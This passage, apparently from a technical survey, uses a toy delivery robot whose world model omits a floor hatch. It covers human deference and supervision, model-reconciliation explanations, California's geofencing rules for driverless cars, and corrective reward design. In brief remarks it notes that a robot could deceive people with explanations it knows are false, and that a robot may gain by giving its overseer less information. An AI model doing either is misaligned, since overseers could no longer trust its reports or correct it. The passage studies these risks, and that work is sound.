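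The ranking of the corridors reverses in the same way. Suppose the human loses 1 in time and attention by handling a trip personally. A robot that always takes the long corridor earns 4 alone. The human takes over whenever the hatch is shut, to get 7 instead of 4, so the pair averages 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.7. A robot that always takes the short corridor earns only 2.2 alone, but the human has to take over only when the hatch is open, so the pair averages 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5.

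The original robot, whose model has no hatch, is therefore the better partner for a human who knows what it lacks. Greenwood and colleagues assume the human has such knowledge and can tell, perhaps from experience, who would do better in each type of case. If the human wrongly thinks the robot looks out for hatches, they will hand it the open days as well, and the pair will earn 2.2. They would earn 4 if the human misplaced the same trust in the robot that is better alone.

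### How reliable the human has to be

The human has been watching every morning and has never misjudged the hatch. Suppose instead that they miss a share m of open hatches. The robot then falls on those days, and deference with redirection earns

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × [4(1 − m) − 50m] = 7.6 − 5.4m.

Deferring to the human is better than the best blind policy, which is worth 4, unless m, the share of open hatches the human misses, exceeds two thirds. It is also better than letting the original robot act alone, which is worth 2.2, unless the human misses every open hatch. If the human can only stop the robot, deferring is worth 7.2 − 5m, which is better than the best blind policy as long as m is below 64 percent.

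False alarms do less harm than missed hatches. If the human sends the robot the long way on a share f of the days when the hatch is shut, the average drops by 3.6f. If the human can redirect the robot but misses one open hatch in ten and raises a false alarm on one safe day in twenty, the average is still 6.88. These figures favor deference by a wide margin, but only because a fall is so much worse than a slow delivery. If a fall were worth 3, the robot would lose only 0.1 per trip by never consulting anyone.

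People miss hazards partly because they stop looking, as the operator in Tempe did. A human who approves a routine proposal nine mornings in ten may come to approve it without checking. The designer can reduce the damage by changing what the robot does when the human doesn't respond. Suppose the human is inattentive on a share m of mornings, whether or not the hatch is open. The robot could take the short corridor unless someone objects, or take the long one unless someone clears the short one.

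| Mornings when the human is inattentive | Short unless the human objects | Long unless the human clears the short one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 25% | 6.25 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| All | 2.2 | 4 |

Requiring clearance is at least as good however attentive the human is. But the human has to respond on nine mornings in ten instead of one in ten, and someone has to tell the designer which corridor needs clearance. Requiring clearance also doesn't help if the human looks and wrongly concludes that the hatch is shut.

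### The case for letting the robot decide

Supervising a robot takes up people's attention, even when they give it reliably. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would never do anything its owner didn't want, but it would be useless. They would prefer a robot that asks only when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is accurate, which it isn't when its world model omits a hazard. In the corridors, the penalty for supervision would have to exceed 3.6 a trip before the robot did better by always taking the long way, and 5.4 before it did better by taking the short way unsupervised. If the robot made a hundred deliveries a day in a building with one hatch, checking each trip would be wasteful, and asking once in the morning would be enough.

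The robot may also know of hazards that the human doesn't. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors detect a partly collapsed shelf bracket that the floor operator can't see. Lifting an item quickly off the shelf is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a fault, so expects the lift to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

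The robot in this model can only go ahead or ask, and asking lowers the reward by 100. If the operator treats a request as a routine question, the answer will be yes, because 49 is more than 0. The robot expects this answer, so it doesn't ask, and it brings down the shelf. If the robot and the operator both understood a request to mean that something is wrong, the operator would stop the lift. The robot assigns a probability of one half to this operator minding a collapse. Even so, the shared understanding adds an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per lift compared with never asking.

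Without it, the operator would intervene only after believing that the chance of a fault was above 34 percent. Tong shows that the operator can reach that belief over time, either by seeing enough accidents or because the robot keeps asking, to its own disadvantage, until the operator learns what a request means.

Learning to work together can be slow when both sides have private information. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, study a machine that advises a human, where each sees things the other doesn't. If they shared everything, the reward they lost while learning would grow only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of available policies. With private information, in the worst case, it grows at least with the square root of the number of policies the machine could use. Going from 100 of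 these policies to 10,000 multiplies this lower bound by 10. The same increase multiplies the bound for a pair that shares everything by only about 1.4, if the human follows a single fixed rule.

A robot that knows more than the human can also influence what the human sees before the human decides. Emmons and colleagues prove that a robot with the same goals as the human may sometimes do best by choosing an action that gives the human less information than an otherwise equivalent one. The choice of action can tell the human something only the robot knows. It can also reveal what the human prefers, though this reason disappears if the human can simply tell the robot. Finally, it can spare the human details that would lead to more mistakes.

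The warehouse and the corridors require conflicting designs. The operator can learn from a request only if the robot makes one rarely, when its own sensors find something wrong. But the delivery robot never finds anything wrong, so it has to submit its plan every time. A robot that might face both kinds of hazard could routinely submit its plans and use a separate alarm for what it detects itself.

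## Model reconciliation between human and robot

Deferring to the human keeps the delivery robot out of the hatch but doesn't change the robot's model, so the human has to check its plan again every morning. The two could instead use what planning researchers call model reconciliation, changing one party's model through explanation or dialogue until a plan makes sense in both. Most of this research is on changing the human's model.

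### Explaining a plan by correcting the human

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define the problem as follows. A robot has a plan that is optimal in its own model, M_R. The person watching judges the plan by M_H, their picture of the robot's model, where it looks wasteful or impossible. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) the lowest cost of any plan in M. The robot starts with a plan π\* for which

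C(π\*, M_R) = C\*(M_R),

and looks for the smallest set of changes that turns M_H into a model M′ for which

C(π\*, M′) = C\*(M′).

This set of changes is the explanation. Each change must also bring the human's picture closer to the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, a robot could deceive people with explanations it knew to be false.

One example is a robot called Fetch, which may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before it moves. It plans to pick up a block, tuck, move and put the block down. The human doesn't know about the requirement, so the tuck looks like a wasted step. Adding "moving requires a tucked arm" to the human's model makes the plan optimal in that model. Here the robot knows about the hazard and the human doesn't, which is the reverse of the corridor example.

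To find an explanation, the robot writes both models as lists of facts like that one. It then uses A\* search, a standard method, to try single changes to the human's model, then pairs, and so on, stopping at the first altered model in which its plan is optimal. Ten differences allow 2^10, or 1,024, altered models, and testing each one means solving a new planning problem. In four block-stacking problems, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, but between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

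A minimal explanation can stop working when the human learns more. Tucking also lowers Fetch's torso, but the human doesn't know this. If they later find out that moving requires a lowered torso, they will expect a separate crouch, and the plan will look wrong again. Fetch can prevent this by explaining both that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it. In block-stacking problems with ten differences, minimal explanations contained two or three changes, while the shortest monotonic explanations contained three to five.

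The order of the facts also matters. In an example from Zhang and Zakershahrak's *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019), Amy wants to go shopping. Her friend Monica tells her that the car is ready, then that the rain will stop, and only then that the shops are closed for a holiday. The first two facts make shopping look better just before the third rules it out. The expected cost of Amy's best plan goes from 5 to 1 and then to 9, a total change of 12. If Monica mentions the holiday first, it goes from 5 to 10 and then to 9, a total change of 6. Their method searches for the order with the smallest total change, though they did not test it on people.

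### Doing what the human expects

A robot can avoid explaining itself by choosing an explicable plan, meaning one that is close to what the human expects and that the robot can still carry out. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two approaches. Their method, MEGA, chooses a plan and an explanation together so as to minimize

(number of changes explained) + α × (extra cost of the plan in the robot's model).

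With a high α, the robot follows its own best plan and explains it. With a low α, it does what the human expects.

Suppose the delivery robot has an accurate copy of the human's model, in which the hatch is open. It still plans with its own model and treats the open hatch as the human's mistake. It can take the short corridor and make one change to the human's model by explaining that there is no open hatch, or it can take the long corridor without an explanation, at an estimated loss of 4. It takes the long corridor if the weighted loss, 4α, is less than 1, so when α is below 0.25. Otherwise it gives the explanation, takes the short corridor and falls through the hatch.

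With a low α, the robot takes the long corridor on exactly the right days, even though its own model gives no reason for the detour. But it has to know each morning what the human expects. Chakraborti and colleagues mention the opposite danger, that the human might be unaware of a safety constraint and so expect a plan that is too costly. A designer choosing α therefore has to judge whether the human's model or the robot's is more likely to be incomplete.

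### How people respond to explanations

In a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas in a mock search-and-rescue mission. A robot works inside a damaged building, while a commander outside has a map from before the disaster that doesn't show where rubble now blocks the way.

In the first experiment, participants played the robot and marked changes on a teammate's outdated map to justify 12 plans. Twelve participants had to convince the teammate that each plan was correct and the best available, and they mostly listed every difference between the maps. Ten others also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimal explanations.

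In the second experiment, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether the robot's route on each map was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. Requesting an explanation lost them 5 points. Those who requested explanations were right in the great majority of cases. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

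Some of the robot's plans were optimal in its own model, some matched what the human expected, and some were in between. The averages show what the robot gave up by conforming to the human's expectations.

| Robot's plan | Changes it had to explain | Cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best in its own model | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| In between | 1 | 8.5 |
| What the human expected | 0 | 16 |

Participants requested explanations less often for plans they expected, but still requested them about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to caution, since people cannot always tell whether a route is the best even on their own map.

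The robot's map was always correct. The researchers warned participants that they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible plan, but included no such plans. Participants therefore showed that they could follow a correct explanation, but the study did not test whether they would reject a false one.

### When the human is right

In the corridor example, the robot's model is the worse one. On an open day, the human's picture of it includes the fact "the hatch is open", which the robot's model lacks. Deleting that fact makes the short corridor optimal in the human's picture. A robot that searched for an explanation as Fetch does could therefore tell the human there is no open hatch. This explanation is complete and as short as possible by the standard definition.

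The result depends on how the human interprets the explanation. It corrects only the human's picture of the robot's model, and does so accurately, because that model contains no open hatch. If the human understands this, they learn that the robot doesn't know about the hatch and send it the long way. But they may instead take the explanation as news about the building, conclude that a crew has shut the hatch, and let the robot go. The robot then falls in, just as it does when the human overlooks the open hatch.

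The search-and-rescue experiment could not distinguish between these two interpretations, because each participant had only one map, which represented both the building and the robot's knowledge of it. People who have grown to trust a robot more are probably more likely to choose the dangerous interpretation. A designer can reduce the risk by having the robot say "my model contains no hatch" instead of "the hatch is not open".

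Zhang and Zakershahrak explicitly assume that the robot takes its own model to be correct. They add in a footnote that a robot that knew its model was wrong should already have updated it. That is fair for known errors, but a robot doesn't know about a hazard its model omits. They also note that an explanation may lead to an "error report" if someone finds that the robot's model is incorrect. This is the best argument for explanations in a case like the hatch, but their method has no step in which the robot uses such a report.

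Short explanations make the human less likely to report errors in the robot's model. On nine days in ten, the hatch is shut and the short corridor is the best choice in both models, so the robot has nothing to explain. If it listed every difference between the models on its first day, as most of the unhurried participants in the first experiment did, the human would learn immediately that the robot's model omitted the hatch. But in a real building, there might be hundreds of harmless differences, and the human could miss the one that mattered. It would be easier for the human to ask which dangers the robot's model includes and look for any that are missing.

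### Dialogue when the robot does not know the human's model

So far the robot has had a copy of the human's picture, which real robots rarely do. Ho and Tran (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, replace the copy with a dialogue. In each round, the robot proposes a plan and some changes to the human's model, and the human gives one of four replies:

- the plan is now optimal in the human's model, so the dialogue ends;
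- some of the changes are redundant, because they add something the human's model already has or remove something it doesn't have;
- the plan cannot work, for reasons the human gives;
- the human still has a cheaper plan.

In one example, block a sits on block b, and the goal is to have b on a. The robot proposes four steps: lift a off b, put it down, pick up b and stack it on a. The human thinks one step is enough, stacking b on a. The robot explains that it must be holding b first. The human suggests picking up b and stacking it, and the robot explains that nothing may be on top of a block it picks up. The human then agrees. The human's and robot's models still differ about what lifting one block off another requires, but the robot has no way to notice because they agree on the plan.

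Ho and Tran tested the method on 12 standard planning problems with a program in place of the human. They damaged the human's model in six ways, such as by removing preconditions or whole actions. The dialogues took between one and seven rounds and produced the same answers as earlier systems that had access to the human's model.

The robot and the human must use the same set of facts, so the original delivery robot could not take part. Suppose instead that its model has a fact for whether the hatch is open but doesn't connect that fact to the short corridor. The robot proposes the short corridor, and the human replies that the plan cannot work because the corridor requires a shut hatch. The robot finds no such requirement in its own model, so it proposes that the human delete it. Ho and Tran's simulated human checks only that the requirement is in its own model, then deletes it and accepts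 the plan. None of the four replies lets the human tell the robot that its model is wrong.

### Updating both models

Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, drop the assumption that either side starts with a correct model. The human and the robot each start with a set of facts about a shared task, and the robot also predicts what the human will do. Their method has five steps:

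1. Both start work on their own plans.
2. The human interrupts, or the robot notices the human doing something it didn't predict. In the second case, the robot describes what it expected and what it saw, and asks the human to explain.
3. A language model reads what the human says, decides whose facts are incomplete and suggests what to add.
4. If the robot lacks a fact, another language model revises its planning model, and the robot describes the update. If the human lacks one, the robot supplies it.
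5. The human restates what the robot said, to confirm that they understood.

This would suit the delivery robot. If it saw the human carry a parcel the long way on an open day, it would ask why. The human would mention the hatch, and the robot could add it to its model. A robot using inverse reinforcement learning would instead infer that the human was careless or preferred long corridors.

However, the method treats reconciliation as complete once each party can predict the other's behavior closely enough. Suppose the human learns that the robot doesn't know about the hatch, and the robot learns that the human avoids the short corridor on some days. If the robot also knew which days, both would predict each other perfectly, and the robot would still fall through the hatch. A designer would also need to require that the human approve of the robot's plan.

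Moorman and colleagues propose an experiment but report no results. A person and a robot would host a dinner party, each starting with correct but incomplete facts, and the researchers would treat their combined facts as the truth. This setup would not test what happens when one side is mistaken, like the human who hasn't heard that a crew has welded the hatch shut.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system that lets the user correct the robot. It runs on a wheelchair with a robot arm, for people with severe motor impairments. The user asks why the robot can't do something, such as grasp a greenish cup. A language model then searches the robot's models for the reason:

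1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all?
2. Can it in fact do what the user asked, so that there is no real disagreement?
3. Has it located such an object in the room?
4. Does some unmet condition block the action? If not, the robot has no training for it.

The robot explains what it finds, and the user can accept the explanation or contradict it. If the robot thinks the microwave is closed and the user says it is open, the robot overwrites its model. If the robot hasn't located the cup, it may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, it adds the cup to its model, and the user steers the arm toward the cup to show where it is.

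Besch and colleagues demonstrated the system on the real robot and tested it in simulation on 40 episodes, running each three times. It correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79 percent of unmet conditions, and it made good recovery suggestions 78 percent of the time. Some errors came from obscure names in the robot's model, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet. Adding a dictionary of such names raised the share of unmet conditions explained correctly to 92 percent. They have not yet run a user study.

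Their conversation starts when the robot can't do something the user wants. An omitted hazard usually has the opposite effect, making the robot attempt things it shouldn't. The delivery robot can take the short corridor, so nobody would ask why it can't. The system would need to support a second kind of question, such as "Why do you think this is safe?"

A robot that lets people overwrite its model also has to decide how far to trust them. In the corridor example, the long corridor is better whenever the chance of an open hatch is above 6.9 percent, so the robot should act on a warning even if it is probably false. It should act on an all-clear only if the all-clear is at least 93.1 percent likely to be right.

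### Describing a hazard the robot has no symbol for

Besch and colleagues distinguish facts about the current scene, which users can correct, from general knowledge about objects and actions. Teaching the robot a new kind of object or skill often requires an expert. A hatch would be a new kind of object for the delivery robot, so its user could not add it with this system.

Sreedharan and colleagues write that people and AI systems need a shared vocabulary for explanation, and they describe methods by which a machine learns to translate its internal representations into agreed terms. These methods help a robot explain itself to a human, but a warning about a hatch must pass from the human to the robot. A language model like the one Moorman and colleagues propose could turn the sentence "there is a hatch in the floor, and you will fall if it is open" into a new fact and a new effect of taking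 the short corridor. The robot would still need a value for a fall, and someone would have to tell it each morning whether the hatch was open.

The human can avoid the problem by telling the robot what to do instead of describing the hazard. The message "do not use the short corridor today", like the order "stop", refers only to an action the robot already has. But the robot learns nothing it can use in another building. It also can't judge when to make an exception, such as when the long corridor is on fire, because it doesn't know how dangerous the short one is.

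The restriction also needs an end date. Suppose each opening lasts one day, but the human always bans the short corridor for three days to be safe. The ban then covers about 17 percent of days unnecessarily, and the average drops from 7.6 to 6.92. If bans ended too early and missed half of the open days, the average would be 4.9. The human should therefore set a longer ban when unsure.

### Geofencing messages to driverless cars

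California has created a channel of this kind for emergencies. The governor signed Assembly Bill 1777 on September 27, 2024 (Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting, *Public Safety To Improve When Autonomous Vehicles Operate On CA Streets*, 2024). The bill added section 38751 to the state's Vehicle Code (reproduced in FindLaw, 2025). The section took effect on July 1, 2026, and covers vehicles with no human operator on board.

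Under this law, an emergency response official, such as a dispatcher, police officer or firefighter, can send the manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message" directing its vehicles to leave or avoid an area. The message must identify the area, for example by address, intersection or coordinates, and state how long the restriction will initially last. The official can extend it later. The message does not have to describe the danger, so an official can direct cars away from a gas leak or a fallen power line even if their world model includes neither.

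The manufacturer has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, and a car at 30 miles an hour covers a mile in that time. For quicker help with a particular car, the manufacturer must staff a telephone line that a remote operator answers within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to stop the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it.

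California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed rules on April 28, 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars already in the area must leave and no others may enter. If cars violate a restriction, the DMV may restrict or suspend the company's permit.

The formal definition is weaker than this summary suggests. An earlier version prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency reopened it. The California DMV's (2026) revised text from January instead requires the manufacturer to issue directions to its fleet. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters had objected that the draft went further than the law. A manufacturer can send a direction on time while its cars are still in the area, just as the delivery robot may already be at the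 hatch when it is told to turn back.

Driverless taxis have continued to get in the way of emergency crews. In September, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) reported that they had made headlines for this in recent months. In October, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported a new state rule that penalizes companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes.

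The channel also covers only emergencies, which the law defines as sudden, unexpected events that demand immediate action. Planned roadworks probably don't qualify, although the crew on site knows where the danger is. On November 17, 2026, the DMV ordered the robotaxi company Waymo to stop driving on California's freeways. Waymo linked the order to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, also reported that the department considered the cars an "imminent hazard". The order keeps them off every freeway, including stretches with no roadworks. Similarly, a permanent ban on the short corridor would send the delivery robot the long way even when the hatch was shut.

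## Instructions and rewards for a robot with a different model

A ban on the short corridor rules out a specific route, but most instructions specify a result and leave the route to the robot. Suppose the human tells the delivery robot to use the quickest route that gets the parcel there. When the hatch is open, this means the long corridor in the human's model, because the robot would fall through the hatch in the short one. The robot's model omits the hatch, so the robot takes the short corridor and falls, even though the instruction is sound and the robot follows it exactly.

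A reward function can fail in the same way. The human might offer 8 for a quick delivery, 4 for a slow one and 0 for none. They might see no need for a separate penalty for falling into a hatch, since a robot that falls delivers nothing and already has a reason to avoid it. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) uses "world-state mismatch" for cases in which the human assumes that a condition implied by an instruction holds, but the robot's picture of the world does not support it. Here the condition is that the robot can tell which routes end in a hatch.

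### Expectations behind a reward

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, treat a reward function as a person's attempt to bring about some behavior. They describe that behavior with expectations about how often the robot should visit certain states. Each expectation consists of a set of states, a relation such as "equal to" or "greater than", and a number between 0 and 1. "Never fall" means the robot visits "fallen" states with a frequency of zero, and "deliver the parcel" means it visits "delivered" states with a frequency above zero. Later visits count for less toward the frequency, just as later rewards count for less toward the total reward.

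The person writes a reward function and uses their beliefs about the robot's model to work out which policies the robot might choose. They consider the reward good enough if all of those policies meet every expectation. The reward is misspecified if any policy that is optimal in the robot's actual model violates an expectation in that model. A reward can therefore be misspecified even if its author made no mistake about what they wanted.

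Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no single reward can produce the right result in both the human's model and the robot's. Suppose a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the human has mistaken each for the other. Any reward that produces the right result in the human's model must favor the switch the human believes is safe, so the robot will press the unsafe one. A reward that makes the robot press the safe switch will look wrong to the human. They conclude that a robot should search for the expectations behind the reward rather than for one "true" reward, which is what the inverse reward design of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues searches for.

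This proof depends on the human being able to reward only the pressing of a switch. In the paper's notation, a reward belongs to a state and an action taken there, and the robot takes no action in the end states. If the human could reward arriving in the safe state, the same reward would work in both models, because the robot would work out for itself which switch to press.

Rewarding results doesn't help the delivery robot, because its model has no state for a fall. Whether one reward can work for both the robot's model and the human's depends on what the human wants. If the human wants only a delivery without a fall, any reward that favors the long corridor will work. If the human also wants a quick delivery whenever the hatch is shut, no fixed reward will work, because the robot would choose the same route every morning, whether the hatch is open or shut.

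### Working back to the expectations

Mechergui and Sreedharan also give an algorithm for a robot that knows the reward and what the human believes about its model, but not the human's expectations. They assume that the human wants the robot to visit some states and never visit others.

1. The robot finds all the policies that are optimal in the human's picture. A state that none of them visits might be forbidden. A state that all of them visit might be a goal.
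2. In its own model, the robot looks for a policy that avoids every possibly forbidden state and visits every possible goal.
3. If it finds one, it follows it. Otherwise it asks about a state that caused a conflict, such as "Do I need to avoid this?", and tries again with the answer.

Each step is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves efficiently. The robot does more than read off the states with high and low rewards, because people also use rewards to hint at a method, and they leave out states they think the robot is certain to reach or certain to miss.

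Tests used five kinds of grid world in which the human was wrong about something, such as where the obstacles were. A program answered the robot's questions. The table shows the averages for the largest grid of each kind, along with the number of expectations that a simplified version of inverse reward design violated.

| World | Grid | Questions | Seconds | Violations by the simplified alternative |
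|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddles | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

A third method, which asks questions about side effects, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. The comparison with inverse reward design is less informative because it used a simplified version that could not ask questions and skipped the inference that defines the original. This version put a positive reward on every possible goal and a negative reward on every possibly forbidden state.

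The new algorithm guarantees that the robot will violate no expectation, but the robot checks this in its own model, which Mechergui and Sreedharan assume is correct and at least as detailed as the human's. The delivery robot's model doesn't meet either condition. Suppose a designer gives it a "fallen" state but forgets to include that the short corridor can lead there, and the human says that "fallen" is the only state to avoid. The robot calculates that the short corridor never leads to "fallen", so it approves its plan to go that way and falls.

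The algorithm could still protect this robot indirectly. Suppose both models include the corridors as places, and the robot gets an up-to-date copy of the human's model each morning. On an open day, no optimal policy in the human's model enters the short corridor, so the short corridor might be forbidden. Every optimal policy uses the long corridor, so that corridor might be a goal. The robot can satisfy both conditions by going the long way, so it does so without asking anything. As with an explicable plan, the robot behaves well because it does what the human expects. It would lose this protection if its copy were a day old.

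### What people leave unsaid

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that what people leave out of instructions is not random, since they often skip what seems obvious. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, study one such case, where people don't mention something because they think it is unavoidable.

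In an example from Tulli and colleagues, a tourist asks a robot for a route to an art museum. The tourist believes that every route crosses the river and passes through the city center, which they would like to see, so they don't ask for either. The robot knows about the metro and plans a trip that misses both. Tulli and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every path from the start to the goal goes through it. The tourist's unstated goals are some of the bottlenecks in the tourist's model, but they need not be bottlenecks in the robot's.

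The robot doesn't know exactly what the person believes, so it considers a set of possible models and collects the bottlenecks from all of them. To test whether a state is a bottleneck, it penalizes passing through that state by more than the reward for reaching the goal, then calculates the best plan. If that plan still has a positive value, it reaches the goal without passing through the state, so the state is not a bottleneck. The robot then works out which combinations of bottlenecks it can visit in its own model. If it can visit them all, it does so without asking, and otherwise it asks the person which ones matter.

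Tulli and colleagues prove that the robot can minimize the expected number of questions by asking first about the bottlenecks it cannot reach. It has to ask about any such state eventually, because it cannot know whether the task is possible until it knows whether the person needs that state. If the person does need it, the robot can stop, since no plan will satisfy the person. If not, the robot has one fewer state to consider.

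In a maze with 64 states, a robot using this strategy asked an average of 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6 for a robot that asked about every bottleneck. In a four-room world of the same size, both averaged 3.2 questions. The preparatory calculations for these problems took about five minutes, which is a long time for such small worlds.

In one study, 54 participants each compared two robots in one of two scenarios. In the first, the participant wanted to visit a museum and pass the port on the way, and believed that the trip required a ferry. In the second, the participant wanted coffee and assumed that the robot could reach only the dark roast. One robot asked about every possible location or action, which took 22 questions for the museum and five for the coffee. The other asked one question about a bottleneck. When asked which robot they would buy, 37 participants chose the one that asked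 a single question. The preference was statistically significant for the museum but not for the coffee. Only 68 percent of participants' answers to the robots' questions matched the best way to carry out the task, although the method assumes that people always answer correctly.

The robot has the richer model in the tourist example and the human has it in the corridor example, but the human stays silent for the same reason in both. On an open day, the human sees no need to say "go the long way" because only the long corridor leads to "delivered" in the human's model. That makes the long corridor a bottleneck in the human's model, though it isn't one in the robot's.

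The robot could discover this even without a hatch in its model, as long as it can imagine that the human believes one of the corridors is a dead end. Both corridors are then possible bottlenecks, and the robot can't use both on one trip, so it asks. If it asks "Do I need to go through the long corridor?", the human answers yes when the hatch is open and no when it is shut. But if it first asks whether it needs to go through the short corridor, the answer is always no. The robot then treats the long corridor as the only remaining possible bottleneck and goes that way even when the hatch is shut.

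### A reward that is wrong on purpose

A human who knows what the robot's model lacks can allow for it, most simply by putting a penalty of 5 on the short corridor. The robot now values that corridor at 8 − 5 = 3, so it takes the long corridor every day and earns 4 instead of 2.2. The penalty affects only the robot's choice and doesn't count as a real loss. This recovers the model loss of 1.8 but not the information loss of 3.6.

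The reward no longer describes what the human wants, since the human doesn't object to the short corridor itself. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that designers should often give an agent a reward that differs from their own goal. They look for the reward that helps a limited agent best achieve the designer's goal.

In the Dark Room experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms on a small grid. Each worm appears in one of the two right-hand corners, and when the bird eats it, the next appears in the other. The middle of the grid has a dark room of two squares, which the bird cannot tell apart. Its model treats them as one place, so it expects to enter on one side and sometimes come out on the other. When the bird's reward is only the number of worms eaten, it keeps entering the dark room and coming out on the side where it started.

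Sorg and colleagues added two terms to the reward, a penalty for being where the model has recently predicted badly and a bonus for actions the bird has seldom tried. Without the bonus, the bird would never build a model. The researchers searched for the best weights on these terms by simulating the bird with many different ones. With the best weights, the bird walks around the dark room. In a second world, called Windy, a fan blows the bird away from the worm. The bird's movements therefore depend on where the worm is, but its model leaves out this dependence. The table gives the worms eaten per step.

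| Reward the bird works with | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|
| None, so it moves at random | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Worms only | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best weights for Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best weights for Windy | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Best possible while avoiding the difficult squares | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The added terms work almost as well in the world they were not chosen for, because they refer to prediction errors in general rather than to a particular square. But a penalty for prediction errors would protect the delivery robot only after its first fall, while the human's penalty on the short corridor works from the first day because the human already knows where the model is wrong.

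### When a corrective reward outlives its reason

Sorg and colleagues also conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's goal. In another experiment, they varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan and chose a new reward for each depth. The altered rewards helped most at intermediate depths and made no difference once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach any worm. But a designer who improves the robot's model and keeps the old penalty can do harm, as in the corridor example.

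| Situation | Average with the penalty | Average without it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's model has no hatch | 4 | 2.2 |
| The model has the hatch, but the robot can't see it | 4 | 4 |
| The model has the hatch, and the robot can see it | 4 | 7.6 |
| No hatch in the model; the short corridor is now safe, and a hatch in the long one is open one day in ten | −1.4 | 8 |

In the third row, the robot sees that the hatch is shut but still values the short corridor at only 3. The penalty cancels the benefit of the better model and sensor that the designer added. In the fourth row, the penalty sends the robot toward the danger. The reward doesn't encode why the short corridor was bad, so the robot cannot notice when that reason no longer applies.

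Research on learning rewards from people describes related failures. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) considers an agent that knows how the world works and learns from a person who doesn't. The reward the agent infers mixes the person's goals with their mistaken beliefs, and can lead to the wrong policy when the agent plans with the true transitions. The penalty on the corridor also mixes a goal, avoiding falls, with a belief about where falls happen, though here the belief starts out correct. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows, in one small example, that even slightly confusing means with ends can cause severe misalignment. A bonus for entering the long corridor would carry this risk, because in a task with many steps, a robot might go in and out repeatedly to collect it.

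*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) finds a similar dependence in a video game where hitting a target causes an explosion. An imperfect model predicts distorted images, and the right reward for a distorted image depends on how that model distorts things. A designer should therefore store a corrective reward with the version of the model it corrects, separately from the description of what people want, and reconsider it whenever the model or the building changes.

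The size of the penalty matters too, even though any penalty above 4 sends the robot the long way. A penalty of 5.8 gives the short corridor its true average of 2.2, so if the long corridor is closed and the alternative is no delivery, worth 0, the robot rightly takes the short one. With a penalty of 100, it would not make the delivery.

### Changing the surroundings

Instead of changing the reward, the human can change the building, for example with the barrier suggested earlier. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, set out a procedure for choosing such changes. From the robot's sample routes, the human estimates the harm it would do and picks the change that maximizes

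(harm before the change − harm after it) − cost of the change.

The robot then plans again, needing only an updated map. If the change makes the robot's task impossible or lowers the task's value by more than an agreed slack, the human undoes the change and tries another.

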